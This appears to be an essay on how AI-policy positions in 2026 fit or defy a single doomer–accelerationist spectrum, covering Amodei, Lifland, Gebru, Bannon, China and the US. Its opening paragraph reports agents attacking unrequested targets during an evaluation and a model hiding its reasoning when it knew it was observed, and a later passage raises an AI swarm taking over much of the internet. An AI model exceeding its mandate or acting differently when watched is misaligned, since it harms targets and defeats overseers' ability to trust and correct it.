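The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is evidence both for and against Narayanan and Kapoor's position. OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack during an evaluation, before anyone had given them an important job, so gradual deployment did not prevent the incident. Detecting deception is also proving difficult. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. But Hugging Face used an open model to defend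 itself, which is the kind of resilience Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

Their argument about liberty is less convincing. They hold that a state should not restrict people based on controversial beliefs that others can reasonably reject. But a company that builds a very powerful system also imposes a risk on everyone else, based on its controversial belief that the system is safe.

### Strict rules without the fear

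Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, give the position of AlgorithmWatch, a European campaign group with concerns similar to Gebru's. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but object to how people calculate them. If someone multiplies even a 1 per cent chance of extinction by an almost unlimited number of future people, the result outweighs any harm to people alive today. Although this calculation looks neutral, it assumes that a large enough benefit to others can outweigh a violation of one person's rights.

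They also describe a slower path to catastrophe, in which human rights violations weaken democracy, a weaker democracy is worse at coordinating, and a society that can't coordinate can't deal with an existential threat. They consider this path about as plausible as a disaster caused by misaligned AI, though they admit part of their argument needs empirical research. Someone who accepted this argument could fear catastrophe and still put today's rights first, so "No" is too crude an answer to the first question.

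Their demands are practical, including assessments of how AI systems affect fundamental rights. *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground* (Arnold and Toner, 2024) lists measures that "doomers" and "ethicists" could both support: independent audits, a public system for tracking incidents, disclosure by developers, and clear liability for harm. Doomers want audits to detect dangerous capabilities and ethicists want them to detect discrimination, so whether their alliance lasts may depend on what auditors are required to look for.

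Gebru doesn't fear extinction, but she wants firms restrained. A single spectrum misplaces her, either as a moderate because of the first view or close to the doomers because of the second. Narayanan and Kapoor share her doubts about forecasts of catastrophe and her concern about corporate power, but they are much more worried that regulation will keep useful AI from spreading.

### Alarmed people who build it

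In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also worries that AI is beginning to improve itself faster than people can understand it. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling later ones, but he now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

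Yet Amodei rejects a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and careful developers can build it safely. His company, Anthropic, is meant to start a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic for one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies usually then take more interest in the practice. He admits that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence but also speeds up the whole field.

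Dario Amodei's demands of his own industry are unusually heavy for an executive. He proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, mandatory testing, outside evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a requirement that safety keep up with capability. Under the speed limit, a much more capable model could not help build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Regulators could block training and internal use as well as public release. TheZvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes him as also wanting states to remain free to go further than federal law.

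Dario Amodei's position is still far from that of others who share his fear. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by a serious attempt at a deal with China. Lifland (2026), writing for the group in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses a model which suggests that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. Anthropic has also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, which Lifland's model suggests would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days. These estimates are very uncertain, but they show how two people can both say "slow down" and mean quite different things.

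Amodei and Lifland's underlying disagreement is about how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and Lifland reads him as implying that a slowdown within the United States may be enough. Lifland expects safety work to take many years, longer than any American lead over China, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. TheZvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. If he would, he and Lifland disagree mainly about whether that is feasible; if not, they also disagree about how dangerous AI is or how much its benefits are worth.

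Many employees are in a similar position. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that in July 2026, more than 1,100 staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for ways to slow AI if necessary. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has written that slowing down would probably be good if it were possible, but that the technology will keep advancing without a coordinated global slowdown. His essay doesn't treat this as a reason to leave the industry. Yudkowsky would answer that a company which keeps building makes the coordination harder. The spectrum places all these people near one another because it doesn't measure whether they think someone who fears the technology should help to build it.

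### Restraint without a global authority

Bannon objects to international rules because of who would be in charge. He has shown no sign of thinking them too strict, and his proposed embargo would be a drastic measure. His row nests because the fifth question happens to come last, which makes him look like a moderate who accepts four steps and stops before the fifth.

Bannon does not always side with the American government either. Justen recounts that Bannon opposed the federal attempts to override state AI laws in 2025, and that when Trump tried again by executive order in December, Bannon called the order "entirely unenforceable" and accused "tech bros" of enriching themselves.

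Some forms of restraint might suit Bannon better than a treaty with a UN agency. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes a proposal that more than two dozen researchers published in October 2026 for a hardware-based pause of about ten years. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. A few companies dominate much of the chip supply chain, so a small group of governments could perhaps enforce most of the pause. Bannon might accept this arrangement, provided the United States led the group, although China would have a strong incentive to develop its own training chips.

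Buterin is nearly Bannon's opposite, more open to international authority and much keener on wide access to AI. On a single spectrum, his fear of AI puts him near Amodei, but his support for wide access puts him near LeCun.

### China and the United States

The same questions can be put to governments, with the caution that governments contain people who disagree.

| | Catastrophe | Bind firms | Slow down | Restrict open release | International rules | Breaks |
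|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | No? | No | No? | No | 0 |
| China | Yes? | Yes | No | Yes? | No? | 1 |

The American row fits the accelerationist end of the spectrum. Michael Kratsios dismissed existential risk at the UN in September 2025 and rejected global governance again in February 2026. In September 2026, Trump refused to slow development because he feared losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. The Accord he signed that month is voluntary, and his government's testing scheme exempts American open models. The row's two uncertain answers reflect the government's coercion of particular companies and its suspicion of Chinese open models.

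China does not fit on a single spectrum. It has bound firms with rules such as the labelling duty of September 2025, and in October 2026 it proposed licences for exporting the weights of its most advanced models. But Nautilus reports that China, like the United States, has refused to slow AI through regulation. A government can control who receives its models without wanting anyone to build them more slowly. Xi Jinping's call in November to keep AI under human control suggests concern about catastrophe, though it may be diplomacy. China also supports a central role for the UN while insisting on respect for national policies, so it could be classified as either for or against international authority.

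The single spectrum may seem natural to Americans partly because their government currently fits it and much of the domestic opposition wants the reverse of what the government wants. The spectrum works less well for a state that wants both fast development and tight control.

### What the line gets right

The best argument for a single spectrum is that it orders people fairly well on how fast AI development should go, the main dispute of autumn 2026. Yudkowsky wants to stop, Lifland wants a pause, Amodei wants to slow down without stopping, and LeCun and Trump oppose a slowdown. Someone guessing which of them would vote for a law to delay the next generation of models will do well with the spectrum and may not need the other axes.

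It also describes a real coalition. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast recorded in September, discusses how safety researchers, the populist left and parts of the populist right ended up on the same side. Jasmine Sun, one of the participants, says much of the left had previously seen safety researchers as part of the Silicon Valley it distrusted. Anger about data centres then combined with alarm about the Hugging Face attack. A map that kept these groups apart would not show the most important political change of the year.

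The coalition is less united about what to do with the time. When Amodei published his legislative proposals, Representative Greg Casar replied that AI too powerful for humans to control should be banned, and pointed to the bill he had written with Bernie Sanders, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Members also disagree about what slowing down means. Amodei prefers to block models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety, while Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research.

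The spectrum could still become more accurate, because labels influence the people they are applied to. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that sceptics of catastrophic risk formed a camp only in 2024, during the fight over California's safety bill. Once people have allies, they have a reason to adopt their allies' views on questions they haven't thought about much, such as open weights or the UN. Bristow and colleagues value people who don't fit neatly into one camp because they can act as "surprising validators", who make one group's concerns understandable to another. If these people start to agree with their own side about everything, repeating the nesting test will give a higher score, even if nobody has found a better reason to hold those views together.
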